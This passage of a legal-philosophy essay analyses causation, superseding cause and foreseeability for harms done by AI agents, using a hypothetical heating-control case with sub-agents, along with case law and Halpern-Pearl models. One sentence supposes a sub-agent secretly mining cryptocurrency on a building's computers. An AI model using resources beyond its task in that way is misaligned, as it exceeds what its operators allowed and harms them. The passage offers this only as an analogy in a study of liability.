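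Adding detail about only one candidate can also skew the result. In the example of the simultaneous commands, a modeller could add a variable, BillingAlone, which is 1 only if the billing command arrives without the scheduling command. The equation becomes Burst = max(Scheduling, BillingAlone). Both commands arrived, so BillingAlone was 0. If it is held at 0, the pipes survive without the scheduling command, so the scheduling command is a cause. The billing command is no longer even part of a cause, although the events of the night are the same. Halpern regards this as a feature, because the extra variable shows that the modeller cares whether the outcome was due to one particular candidate. In a lawsuit, though, an expert working for the billing sub-agent's developer would have a motive to choose this model.

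Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, proves that adding variables can switch a verdict between yes and no infinitely often, even if the relations among the original variables stay the same. Suitable assumptions about normality limit this instability. An added variable can then change a yes to a no, but no later addition can change it back. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a verdict is better supported if it stays the same as the model grows. They also point out that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once the variables are chosen, the equations can in principle be tested. An investigator could therefore publish the model, add the sub-agents and the controller as variables, and report whether the verdict changes.

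### Whether causation passes along a chain

Reasoning link by link through a long chain of agents and scripts is valid only if causation is transitive, meaning that whenever *a* causes *b* and *b* causes *c*, *a* causes *c*. An example of such reasoning is that the upstream agent caused the script, the script caused the heating to drop, and the drop caused the burst, so the upstream agent caused the burst.

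*Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) discusses a standard counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

Suppose, in a variant of the heating case, that the upstream agent writes the control script without a minimum temperature, but also writes an alarm script that turns the heating back up when the building gets close to freezing. The control script lets the temperature drop, the alarm script responds, and the pipes survive. The equations are Alarm = Drop and Safe = max(1 − Drop, Alarm). The drop caused the alarm, and the alarm caused the pipes to survive. But the pipes would also have been safe without the drop, whichever variables are held fixed,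 so on the Halpern-Pearl definition the drop did not cause them to survive. A developer who checked only each link in the chain would wrongly credit the control script with saving the pipes.

The philosopher David Lewis defended the transitivity of causation, partly because his theory needed it to handle preemption. *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* explains why with a bowling example. Hit's ball knocks over a pin that Miss's ball would otherwise have knocked over, so the pin's fall does not depend on Hit's throw. But the fall depends on the last part of the ball's roll, after Miss's ball can no longer reach the pin, and that part depends on the throw. Lewis counts such a chain of dependence as causation, which makes Hit's throw a cause.

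*Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004) defends its view by accepting the odd conclusions. On this view, the boulder did cause the hiker to survive. The claim sounds wrong because boulders generally endanger hikers, but that general tendency doesn't settle what this boulder did. Objecting that the hiker would have survived without the boulder isn't enough either, since the pin would also have fallen without Hit's throw, and the throw still caused it to fall.

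Halpern and Pearl reply in *Causes and Explanations* that their definition handles the standard cases of preemption without transitivity. If it does, Lewis loses his main reason for insisting on transitivity. They also object that although the temperature drop caused the pipes to survive in a particular way, through an alarm, it does not follow that the drop caused them to survive at all, as Lewis's argument requires. Their position seems stronger than Lewis's, at least for assigning responsibility, where the question is usually whether the harm happened and not exactly how.

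Ned Hall offers a compromise by distinguishing two concepts of causation. Production, in which one event brings about another through a connected process, is transitive. Dependence, in which one event would not have happened without another, is not transitive, but only dependence covers omissions. The upstream agent's mistake in the heating case was an omission. So if Hall is right, nobody can connect the missing minimum to the burst by showing that each step caused the next. The tenants would have to show that a minimum would have saved the pipes.

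*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) notes that even philosophers who reject transitivity in general accept it for simple chains in which the final effect depends on the first cause. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) proves, for its own definition of causation, that transitivity holds if the first cause reaches the effect only through the intermediate step. Variant A has this structure, but the alarm case does not, because the drop both endangered the pipes and set off the alarm.

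Even if an act can lead to a harm by only one route, showing that each step caused the next may not show that the act caused the harm when the intermediate step can take more than two values. Suppose the pipes freeze at any setting below 5°C, and the upstream agent's instructions lead the sub-agent to choose 3°C when it would otherwise have chosen 4°C. The instructions caused the setting of 3°C, and that setting caused the burst, but the instructions made no difference to whether the pipes burst. Instructions to sub-agents probably often change how a job is done without changing the result. It is safer to test directly whether the upstream act made a difference to the harm than to infer it from the individual steps.

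### Whether norms are part of causation

The appeal to normality blurs the distinction between causal and normative accounts. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, "normal" can refer to what is statistically typical, but also to what follows social conventions or moral obligations. If someone leaves work at the usual time, meets unusually heavy traffic and gets home late, people blame the traffic, although leaving ten minutes earlier would also have avoided the delay.

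Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that norms influence which alternatives people consider relevant, and that people's causal intuitions depend on those alternatives. They count both what usually happens and what ought to happen as norms. They propose this account to explain studies in which people's moral judgments affected their causal judgments.

The pipes would have survived if the upstream agent, the controller's maker, a tenant or a passing plumber had set a minimum temperature, so all four omissions pass the but-for test. An investigator who lists only the agent's and the maker's omissions has relied on a view about who should have acted.

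Wright would answer that whether something contributed to a harm is an empirical question, and that importance and responsibility are further judgments. This is right about much of the heating case. Whether a minimum of 12°C would have kept the pipes from freezing is a question of physics and software that an engineer could test. Evidence about how people select causes does not show that the physics depends on norms. But someone still has to choose an alternative to compare with the actual conduct, and for an omission that alternative usually comes from a standard of conduct.

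What an AI agent usually does can differ sharply from what it ought to do. The rerunning method of Shen and colleagues uses the agent's usual conduct as its standard, so it doesn't detect the omission of a minimum temperature when the agent habitually leaves one out. An investigator who compared the script with one a competent heating engineer would write could find that the omission caused the burst.

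## Deciding whether the intermediary breaks the chain

Tests of causation identify too many causes to settle who is liable. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) discusses an example in which David Lewis imagines writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets one candidate a job, the runner-up takes a job elsewhere, and over the years many people meet different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children eventually die, and since they would never have lived or died without the letter, it is a but-for cause of their deaths.

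No court would hold Lewis liable for them, because the law also requires proximate cause. Part of that requirement concerns intervening acts, which are acts or events that follow the defendant's conduct and help cause the harm. An intervening act that ends the earlier actor's liability is called a superseding cause.

In variant B of the heating case, the intervening act is the sub-agent lowering the setting, and in variant C it is the technician copying the script. The upstream agent cannot be liable, but the developer and the property firm contributed to the damage largely through its actions, so a later act that breaks the chain could excuse them.

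### Scott v Shepherd

*Scott v Shepherd*, an English case from 1773, involved two intermediaries. Shepherd threw a lit squib, a small firework, into a crowded market house in Somerset. It landed on the table of Yates, a gingerbread seller. A bystander called Willis threw it across the market to protect himself and Yates. It landed among the goods of another trader, Ryal, who threw it away in turn. It hit Scott in the face as it exploded and put out one of his eyes.

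The majority held Shepherd liable. Chief Justice De Grey did not regard Willis and Ryal as free agents, because they acted "under a compulsive necessity for their own safety". Justice Nares pointed out that neither man had given the squib any new power to do harm. Justice Blackstone dissented, arguing that Shepherd's act was over once the squib lay at rest on Yates's stall, and that the other two men then used their own judgment. He worried that liability would otherwise have no end. He gave the example of a man who throws a football into the street, where a hundred people kick it about until it breaks a shop window. In his view, the shopkeeper should sue only the person who kicked it at the window.

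The disagreement was partly technical. English law then had separate forms of action for direct and indirect injuries, and Blackstone objected that Scott had used the form for direct injuries. He thought Shepherd would probably have been liable under the form for indirect injuries.

The judges' reasons lead to different results for AI-created intermediaries. In variant C, the technician gave the script a new direction, which breaks the chain on Blackstone's reasoning. On Nares's reasoning the chain holds, because the script lacked a minimum temperature from the start and the technician gave it no new power to do harm. De Grey's reasoning would not help the tenants of the second building, because nothing forced the technician to copy the script. In variant B, Nares's reasoning helps the tenants less, because the sub-agent added something harmful when it chose the low setting. They would have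 to argue, with De Grey, that the sub-agent was not a free agent.

### Free, deliberate and informed acts

Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law* turned the idea of a free agent into the general principle that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first actor of criminal responsibility. The principle applies only when the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting together.

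The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, relied on this principle in *R v Kennedy* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. *Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary on the case, explains that Kennedy did not cause the death because the man made a voluntary and informed decision to inject. The court also overruled an earlier decision against someone who had held a belt tight around a drug user's arm during the injection. On this view, people can make an act much easier or more likely without causing it. The judgment quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging a person to act does not cause the act the way putting a kettle on the stove causes it to boil.

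The court mentioned exceptions to this principle for the young, the vulnerable, people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and cases of duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Similar reasoning supports the innocent-agent doctrine in criminal law. Under this doctrine, someone who commits a crime through a person who lacks the capacity or knowledge to be guilty of it counts as having committed it personally.

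The doctrine can apply even when the innocent agent doesn't follow the plan. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and told her it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and her five-year-old son later gave the baby a fatal dose. The court treated the mother as if she had given the poison herself. The sub-agent in variant B resembles the boy in that nobody told it to do what it did. But the mother intended the death, and nobody in the heating case intended to burst the pipes. The doctrine would apply directly only if someone had used the agents to freeze the building on purpose.

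Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that experimental psychology supports the two main principles Hart and Honoré found in common sense: people treat voluntary choices as special among causes, and they treat abnormal events the same way. For example, people tend to blame a hurricane for wrecked houses where hurricanes never happen, but blame the owners' failure to prepare where hurricanes happen every year. This is good evidence about how people think, but it does not show that courts ought to think the same way, or that people would extend the principle about voluntary choices to the choices of an AI agent.

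### When the fault lies in creating the risk

In the law of negligence, an earlier actor can remain liable even if someone else later made a free and informed choice. Under section 19 of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits another person's misconduct. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing Duncan is very drunk. Duncan then runs down Petra. Duncan's driving does not excuse Owen, because the danger of that driving made it careless to hand over the keys.

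Under Section 34, if an independent act or a force of nature also caused the harm, the earlier actor is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the earlier conduct wrongful. If the sub-agent had e-mailed a tenant's private letters to a newspaper, a company whose only fault was leaving out a minimum temperature would not be liable, because that omission is careless for reasons unrelated to privacy.

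*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) quotes the American judge Richard Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape. The zoo cannot avoid liability for a mauling by arguing that the tiger was the superseding cause, because the zoo had a duty to guard against exactly that.

American courts once gave more weight to whether the later act was deliberate. In a Kentucky case from 1910, a railway negligently spilled petrol into a street, and the petrol exploded. The court held that the railway would escape liability if a bystander had lit the petrol on purpose, but not if he had dropped a match while lighting a cigar. According to Kowert, courts now tend to decide both kinds of case by whether the later act was foreseeable. The Third Restatement drops the word "superseding", but according to Open Casebook it reaches much the same results as the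 Second.

The rule varies from state to state. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) describes a lower court's rule that even a crime does not break the chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the foreseeable risks. Connecticut has abolished superseding cause for later acts that were merely negligent, but keeps it for unforeseeable intentional wrongs, forces of nature and crimes. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) held that this includes criminally reckless conduct. In California, the Judicial Council's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), requires a defendant who blames a third party's later misconduct to prove, among other things, that a reasonable person would find it a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation. That would be hard to prove about a technician who copies a money-saving script to a similar building.

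Careless later acts do sometimes excuse the earlier actor. In *Braun v. New Hope Township* (2002), a farmer's tractor broke a "road closed" sign that stood in the middle of a road. The township put it back, but lower than before and at the side of the road. An accident happened a month later, and the court held that the township's poor repair was a superseding cause and that the farmer was not liable. The technician in variant C would resemble the township if the technician's employer had reviewed the script, adapted it for the second building and still set no minimum, because another responsible party would then have taken charge of the hazard.

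### What a sub-agent resembles

None of these rules was written for AI agents, so lawyers have to reason by analogy. An analogy is useful only if the sub-agent shares the feature that the legal result depends on.

| Comparison | Feature that explains the legal result | Does the sub-agent in variant B have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thrown object | It makes no choices | No. It chose the setting |
| Dangerous animal | Its keeper can control it and knows that it is dangerous | Partly. The firm could limit its permissions but may not have known its habits |
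| Young child | It lacks the capacity for an informed choice | Unclear. It may be able to explain how pipes freeze and still overlook the danger |
| Employee | It works for someone else's purposes and under their control | Largely. It was trying to cut the firm's heating costs |
| Free adult | It chooses freely, knows the relevant facts and can answer for the result | Mostly not. It had no weather forecast, and nobody can sue it |

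The thrown object is a good comparison for the script in variant A but a poor one for a sub-agent, because a sub-agent chooses its own steps and nobody could predict them from how the upstream agent started it.

An animal also moves by itself, but the judges in *Scott v Shepherd* agreed that this does not break the chain. Nares compared Shepherd to someone who turns a mad ox loose in a crowd. Even Blackstone made an exception for wild beasts, which he called mere instruments of the person who releases them. So behaving unpredictably is not enough to make something an independent actor. The comparison with a sub-agent is weaker in one respect, because an ox cannot read a specification or give reasons for a plan. Blackstone distinguished the beast from "rational agents", and a defendant could argue that a sub-agent belongs with the rational agents.

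The law treats children specially because their understanding is limited. Kowert's comparison of new AI software to a child's brain, which experience will shape, is instead about where behaviour comes from. Sub-agents' understanding is uneven. A model that would correctly answer a question about the freezing point of water may choose 3°C when the task mentions only costs.

The employee comparison differs from the others because vicarious liability rests on the employee's relationship with the employer rather than on any lack of choice. An employee is usually a free adult. Employers can escape liability if the employee was on a "frolic", meaning a venture outside the job. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that AI agents "have no frolics to engage in", because they exist only to carry out the purposes that people coded into them. This is doubtful for agents built on language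 models, since engineers train these models and do not code their purposes line by line. A sub-agent that began mining cryptocurrency on the building's computers would be doing something very like a frolic. Lior's other reasons are stronger. The people behind an AI agent can select, train and monitor it, and the agent has no money of its own. In variant B the argument about frolics hardly matters, because lowering the heating was a way of doing the job.

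Moral philosophers still dispute whether a designed agent could be free in the way an adult is. Variant B does not depend on settling that dispute, because the sub-agent had no forecast and so did not make an informed choice. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, the chain would remain intact even if the sub-agent were human. If the sub-agent had received a forecast of hard frost, a court would find the question of its freedom harder to avoid.

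It would still have a good reason not to treat the sub-agent as a free adult. When a person's free choice breaks the chain, responsibility normally passes to that person. A sub-agent cannot take on responsibility, so the tenants would have nobody to sue for the act that damaged their homes. This doesn't prove that sub-agents lack freedom, but it removes much of the point of applying the principle to them. The innocent agent seems the best comparison for deciding whether a sub-agent breaks the chain, although the employee is a better one for deciding who should pay.

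### Whether unpredictable behaviour could excuse a developer

Kowert discusses legal scholar Matthew Scherer's (2016) suggestion that a learning AI system's behaviour could itself be a superseding cause. Such a system keeps learning from experience after its developer sells it, and the developer cannot predict what it will learn. If the resulting behaviour is unforeseeable enough, a court might treat it as a new cause for which the developer is not liable. The argument has some appeal because it seems unfair to make a company pay for harm it could not have anticipated, and courts have long used the doctrine to avoid such results.

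Kowert nevertheless doubts that the doctrine will fully protect developers, partly because courts seldom require a defendant to have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site. The car knocked a worker into a container of boiling-hot liquid, and he caught fire. The worker sued the contractor for failing to secure the site. The court left foreseeability to the jury and held that the contractor need not have anticipated the precise way the accident happened.

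Another reason is that courts need the doctrine less than they once did. It developed when they could not divide damages between wrongdoers, so a person slightly at fault might have to pay for everything, and excusing that person completely could seem fairer. Most American states now use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault and can give a minor wrongdoer a small share.

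Most of Kowert's examples involve a person who misuses an AI system or handles its output carelessly. In one, a driver swerves towards a self-driving car for fun, to see how it will react. Kowert's argument therefore applies more directly to the technician in variant C than to the sub-agent in variant B.

For variant B, Posner's tiger is the better argument against the defence. The property firm let the sub-agent send any setting without approval. If that was careless, it was because the sub-agent might choose a dangerous setting, so the firm cannot treat that choice as an unrelated event. A developer that argues its agents are unpredictable also comes close to admitting that they needed limits. California has gone further and barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

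Scherer's argument also fits today's sub-agents less well than the systems he had in mind. A sub-agent's language model usually does not keep learning from its owner after release, although stored memories can change its behavior. It is unpredictable mainly because it is used in new situations, and a developer can test it in many of these beforehand.

The defence is more plausible if a person takes control of the sub-agent. If an intruder broke into the firm's system and ordered the sub-agent to freeze the building, the firm could point to the intruder's crime rather than to the sub-agent's unpredictability. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2003), the firm would have to show that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone was likely to take advantage of the situation to commit that type of act. This would be difficult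 to show if the firm had left the system without a password.

### Sensitive and insensitive causation

Woodward offers a way to judge the strength of a causal link without first deciding who counts as a free agent. A causal claim is sensitive if it is true in the actual circumstances but would be false in somewhat different ones. Lewis's letter is a very sensitive cause of the later deaths, because the chain would have failed if, for example, someone's great-grandfather had left a bar a little earlier. A point-blank shooting is an insensitive cause of death, because only remarkable circumstances would save the victim.

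If *c* is the act and *e* is the harm, causal claims of this kind involve two conditional statements:

1. If *c* happens, *e* happens.
2. If *c* does not happen, *e* does not happen.

The but-for test uses the second statement, while sensitivity depends mainly on whether the first would remain true if circumstances were different. For Lewis's letter, the second statement holds across most circumstances, since without the letter those particular people would usually never exist. The letter seems an odd cause of their deaths because the first statement would easily become false if circumstances changed.

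A long causal chain is not necessarily sensitive to circumstances. A shooting can be described as one step or as a long series of changes in the victim's body, but the extra detail does not make the death any easier to prevent. Similarly, a task that passes through ten sub-agents may lead to the same result in almost any circumstances, while the result of a single handoff may depend on a coincidence.

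Woodward thinks people give special weight to human choices when they judge sensitivity. In an example from Ned Hall, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have shot down Suzy, and Suzy goes on to bomb her target. Many people hesitate to say that Billy caused the bombing, since Suzy could have changed her mind. Halpern and Pearl suggested that people would hesitate less if pre-programmed drones replaced Suzy and the enemy pilot, and Woodward thinks this is probably right. A sub-agent falls between Suzy and a drone, since it selects its own actions but may do so very consistently.

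Attributing an outcome to a sensitive cause can also draw attention away from the people whose choices matter more. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* discusses Samantha, who lives in a society that denies education to people with dark skin. Her genes for dark skin make a difference to whether she can read, but saying that they cause her illiteracy would be misleading, because they would have no such effect without the prejudice.

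Rerunning an agent, as Shen and colleagues did to locate failures, could also show how sensitive the link is. Suppose an investigator reruns the sub-agent in 100 altered situations, with the task reworded, different heating bills or a slightly milder night. The link is fairly insensitive if the pipes would burst in 90 of them, and very sensitive if they would burst in only 4. Repeating the original situation 100 times would not be enough, because a sub-agent could choose the dangerous setting almost every time in that situation and almost never in any other. Woodward similarly points out that a poison that works only in special circumstances may be deadlier in those circumstances than one that works in many.

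The result depends on which changes the investigator counts as small. Woodward accepts that this partly depends on people's interests, but replies that once someone has specified the changes, whether the harm would still have followed is a matter of fact. An expert witness should therefore list the changes as well as the score.

A more serious difficulty is that sensitivity is a poor guide to fault. Someone who kills with the unreliable poison is still a murderer. Letting a tiger escape is also a fairly sensitive cause of any particular mauling, since the victim could easily have taken another street. Woodward aims to explain which causal claims seem natural to people, not to propose a rule of liability. A sensitive link does indicate that the earlier actor had little control over the outcome, which seems relevant to responsibility even if it is no excuse by itself.

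### The heating case under both tests

In variant A, both tests give the same result. No person's choice comes between the script and the pipes, and a freezing night in winter is not abnormal, so on Hart and Honoré's account nothing breaks the chain. If the building is somewhere with cold winters, the link is also insensitive. Slightly milder weather might have saved the pipes that night, but without a minimum temperature they would probably have burst on another. In a city that has one frost in thirty years, the companies behind the script would have a stronger case under both tests, because the frost would be abnormal and the damage would depend on a rare event.

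Hart and Honoré's principle and Woodward's test can disagree in variant B. The principle leaves the chain intact because the sub-agent's choice was uninformed. Woodward's test depends on what the sub-agent would have done in similar situations. If the sub-agent would nearly always have lowered the heating too far, the link from the upstream agent's instruction to the damage is strong. If it did so only because of an odd figure in one heating bill, the link is weak, even though no free agent intervened.

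The tests differ most in variant C. Hart and Honoré's principle depends on what the technician knew, while Woodward's test depends on how easily the technician might have acted differently.

| Did the technician know that the script had no minimum? | Was copying scripts routine? | Hart and Honoré | Woodward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Chain broken | Fairly strong link |
| Yes | No | Chain broken | Weak link |
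| No | Yes | Chain intact | Fairly strong link |
| No | No | Chain intact | Weak link |

The first row describes a technician who knows about the missing minimum but works for a company that copies every money-saving script to all its buildings. The technician's choice is free and informed, but it was always likely. A technician who understood the danger would often refuse or add a minimum, so such cases may be uncommon, and that possibility weakens the link. This technician also may not "intend to exploit" the situation in Hart and Honoré's sense, because they want the savings and not the burst pipes. In a negligence claim, section 34 would probably matter more than either test. If the script was careless partly because others were likely to reuse it, the technician's knowledge would not automatically excuse the companies behind it, just as Duncan's decision to drive does not excuse Owen.

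In the last row, a technician who knows nothing of the flaw happens to find the script and tries it in the second building on a whim. Hart and Honoré's principle does not excuse the companies, because the technician acted by mistake. The mistake would be even clearer if the upstream agent had described the script as safe for any building. But the damage depended on an unlikely decision that neither the upstream agent nor the companies controlled. Woodward's test takes account of this dependence, while Hart and Honoré's principle does not, and a court could consider it when deciding whether reuse in another building was one of the risks that made the script careless.

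## Deciding whether the harm was foreseeable

In variant C, the technician's copying may not excuse the companies if reuse of the script was one of the risks that made their conduct careless. A similar question arises in every negligence claim, even when nobody intervenes. The scope-of-risk test in section 29 of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* limits a careless person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless.

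The Restatement gives the example of a hunter who comes home and hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, even though it would not have happened if he had kept the gun. Handing it over was careless because the child might shoot someone, and her injury did not result from that risk.

The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the test in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). Two homeowners took a trampoline apart and left the pieces loose in their yard, about 38 feet from a rural road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and rolled his car. The trial judge ruled that the accident was unforeseeable and dismissed his claim. The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial. Justice Hecht wrote that judges should consider all the harms that could have made the conduct careless, and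 then decide whether a jury could reasonably find the actual harm among them. A jury could find that strong winds are common enough in Iowa in September that a loose trampoline near a road endangers drivers.

Justice Cady agreed with the result but wanted to know how the wind had lifted the trampoline. He thought a judge might be right to rule the accident outside the risk if the fabric had been lying flat on the ground. Judges who accept the same test can therefore disagree about how much of the mechanism a careful person had to foresee.

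### Unexpected victims, harms and routes

In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (Cardozo, 1928), railway guards helped a man with a package onto a moving train. He dropped the package, which contained fireworks, and the explosion brought down scales that hit Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting on the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim because, although the guards may have been careless towards the man, nothing about a package wrapped in newspaper suggested any danger to her. In the heating case, the tenants of the block are obvious potential victims. The tenants of the second building in variant C are closer to Palsgraf's position, unless a careful company would have expected others to reuse the script.

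*The Wagon Mound* (1961) concerned an unexpected kind of harm. A ship's crew spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working. The oil caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, accepted that the ship's operators could have foreseen oil fouling the wharf. But it found on the evidence that they could not have foreseen that oil spread on water would burn, so they were not liable for the fire.

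In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the kind of harm was foreseeable but the way it happened was not. Post Office workers in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. The younger one tripped over a lamp and knocked it into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded. He fell in and was badly burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected his claim.

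The House of Lords reversed the decision. Lord Guest reasoned that an explosion is only one way a paraffin lamp can burn a child. Lord Jenkins pointed out that on the lower courts' view, a boy who set his clothes alight with the lamp could recover damages, while a boy whose lamp exploded in his face would get nothing. Lord Reid added that a defendant is liable even if the damage is much greater than anyone could foresee, as long as it is of a foreseeable kind.

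*Hughes* supports the tenants' case in variant B, because frozen pipes are a foreseeable result of setting the heating too low, even if nobody could have predicted that a sub-agent would do it. But *Hughes* and *The Wagon Mound* also show how much depends on the description of the harm. In *The Wagon Mound*, "damage to the wharf by oil" would have covered both the fouling and the fire, and one of the Scottish judges in *Hughes* thought an explosion was a different kind of event from an ordinary burn.

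### Three descriptions of the heating case

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) predicts that people injured by AI agents will describe the risk in general terms, while defendants will point to the particular chain of events. The table gives three possible descriptions of variant B.

| Description of what happened | Foreseeable? | Problem with the description |
|---|---|---|
| This sub-agent lowers this setting on this night | No | Hardly any accident is foreseeable in such detail |
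| An automated change takes the heating below a safe limit | Probably | Someone has to say what the limit is for |
| Heating fails in winter | Yes | It covers harms that have little to do with the carelessness |

The first description would excuse almost everyone, and the third almost no one. Suppose a tenant leaves her cold flat for a hotel and a taxi hits her on the way. The heating did fail in winter, and a minimum temperature would have kept her at home, but people don't set minimum temperatures to prevent taxi accidents.

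A court can justify its choice of description by looking at the precaution the defendant left out. A careful company would set a minimum temperature so that no bad setting, whatever its source, could freeze the pipes. That reason involves the low setting, the cold weather and the pipes, so the description should include them. It should omit the sub-agent's identity and the date, which are irrelevant to that reason. The result is close to the middle description but adds the purpose of the limit, and it covers the burst pipes in variant B.

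It is sometimes doubtful whether a harm was foreseeable. If a tenant plugged in an old electric heater to keep warm and it set fire to the flat, a jury could reasonably decide either way.

### Whether the test limits liability at all

Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, deny that any one description of a risk is the right one. In their example, someone carelessly winds another person's antique clock too tight. A passing driver sees this through the window, gets distracted and crashes into the clock owner's car. "Damage to the owner's property" and "damage to the owner's clock" both accurately describe the risk, but only the first covers the crash.

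They consider three ways of choosing a description and reject all of them. The first is to use the description ordinary people would give, but people might not agree on one, and what they say is not always reasonable. The second is to make a moral judgment about who should pay, but that would make the foreseeability test unnecessary. The third is to have legislators list the forbidden risks in advance, but no list would cover every way of being careless.

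Starting from the precaution answers part of this objection. People wind a clock gently to protect the clock, not passing cars. Sometimes the law states the reason for a precaution. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a statute required ships to carry animals in separate pens to prevent disease, so a shipowner without pens was not liable when a storm washed the sheep overboard. A written specification for a heating controller could settle the matter in the same way if it stated that the minimum temperature was meant to protect the pipes.

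But most precautions protect against several things at once, which leads to Hurd and Moore's other objection. Under a well-known formula from the American judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Hurd and Moore argue that a sensible person would add up all the harms:

B < P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + P₃L₃ + …

B is the burden of the precaution, each P is the probability of a harm, and each L is the size of that harm.

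Suppose that leaving out a minimum temperature creates a 1% chance of $100,000 of damage from burst pipes, a 0.5% chance of $60,000 in medical costs, and a 1% chance of $2,000 of damage to a tenant's piano. The expected losses are $1,000, $300 and $20, or $1,320 in total. If adding the minimum costs $1,310, leaving it out is careless only because of the piano. If adding it costs $1,200, the other two risks are enough to make leaving it out careless. It would be strange if the piano's owner could recover in the first case but not in the second, where the omission is more careless.

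Hurd and Moore conclude that every risk counts towards carelessness. If so, any harm that careless conduct causes is within the risk, and the scope-of-risk test no longer limits liability. They object that letting courts ignore very unlikely harms would replace the test with a question about probability alone. It would also excuse someone who ran a tiny risk of an enormous harm for no good reason.

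Their argument is convincing against treating the test as a formula, but less convincing as a reason to abandon it, because juries can tell the main reasons for a precaution from the marginal ones. They can see, for example, that frozen pipes are a main reason for setting a minimum temperature and that taxi accidents are barely a reason. In closer cases, such as the electric heater, a verdict that the harm was "foreseeable" will partly be a judgment about fairness.

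### Abungu's argument from design choices

Abungu worries that foreseeability will limit liability too much. A developer may argue that its agent caused harm in a way so new or obscure that nobody could have predicted it. Abungu replies that the developer's own choices made the agent obscure.

Abungu argues that developers should not escape liability because their systems are unpredictable, when they accepted that unpredictability in exchange for performance. The argument starts from how engineers simplify problems. The designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify the performance they want and let training find the means. They prefer large neural networks to simpler models, such as decision trees, because the networks are more accurate, although people cannot easily interpret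 them. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward and let the model learn how to obtain it. American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose conduct made the plaintiff's case hard to prove, and Abungu wants the same logic to apply to AI developers.

Abungu responds well to the objection that the whole industry builds models this way, pointing out that courts have often found an industry's customs careless. He is less persuasive against the objection that such systems are inherently unpredictable. A decision tree could not write the heating script or brief a sub-agent, so the developer may have had to choose between an opaque agent and no agent. But even a developer that cannot make its agent predictable can decide where to release it and what limits to build in, and that may be enough for Abungu's purpose.

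Abungu does not propose to relax foreseeability throughout negligence law. He treats duty, breach and proximate cause separately.

| Stage | Who usually decides | Abungu's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: did the developer have to take care to protect the injured person? | Judge | Treat personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable |
| Breach: did the developer take reasonable care? | Jury | No change |
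| Proximate cause: was the injury of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk? | Jury | No change |

The change at the duty stage would matter more in some states than in others. Oregon's courts already presume a duty. Iowa and Nebraska follow the Third Restatement, under which foreseeability is a factor in deciding breach but not duty (Steenson, 2023). Judges in those states can still deny a duty on policy grounds, but Abungu would limit this to extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, and Abungu would have them use the broad category in the table instead.

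Abungu gives the example of a hospital agent that wrongly gives a heart patient's surgery a low priority, and the patient dies. Under the fact-specific approach, the family may have to show at the outset that this particular scheduling error was foreseeable, and a judge could dismiss the claim before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's proposal, the claim would pass the duty stage because the agent's error caused a personal injury.

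The broad category excludes very little, so it raises Hurd and Moore's concern that the test would no longer limit liability. Abungu relies on the later stages to limit it. But this weakens the protection he offers claimants, because by his own account a claim can still fail at the proximate-cause stage if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. A developer that fails to persuade the judge that the harm took too novel a path can make the same argument to the jury. If developers are responsible for their agents' unpredictability, it is hard to see why that should matter only for duty. Abungu accepts that the argument extends beyond duty, but thinks juries already give both sides a fair chance. Another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, would apply a broad view of foreseeability at the proximate-cause stage too.

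The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that work with little or no human oversight, so it would not help the tenants recover the cost of ruined floors and furniture. A tenant hurt by a falling wet ceiling could use it against the developer but not against the property firm.

### What each party could have foreseen

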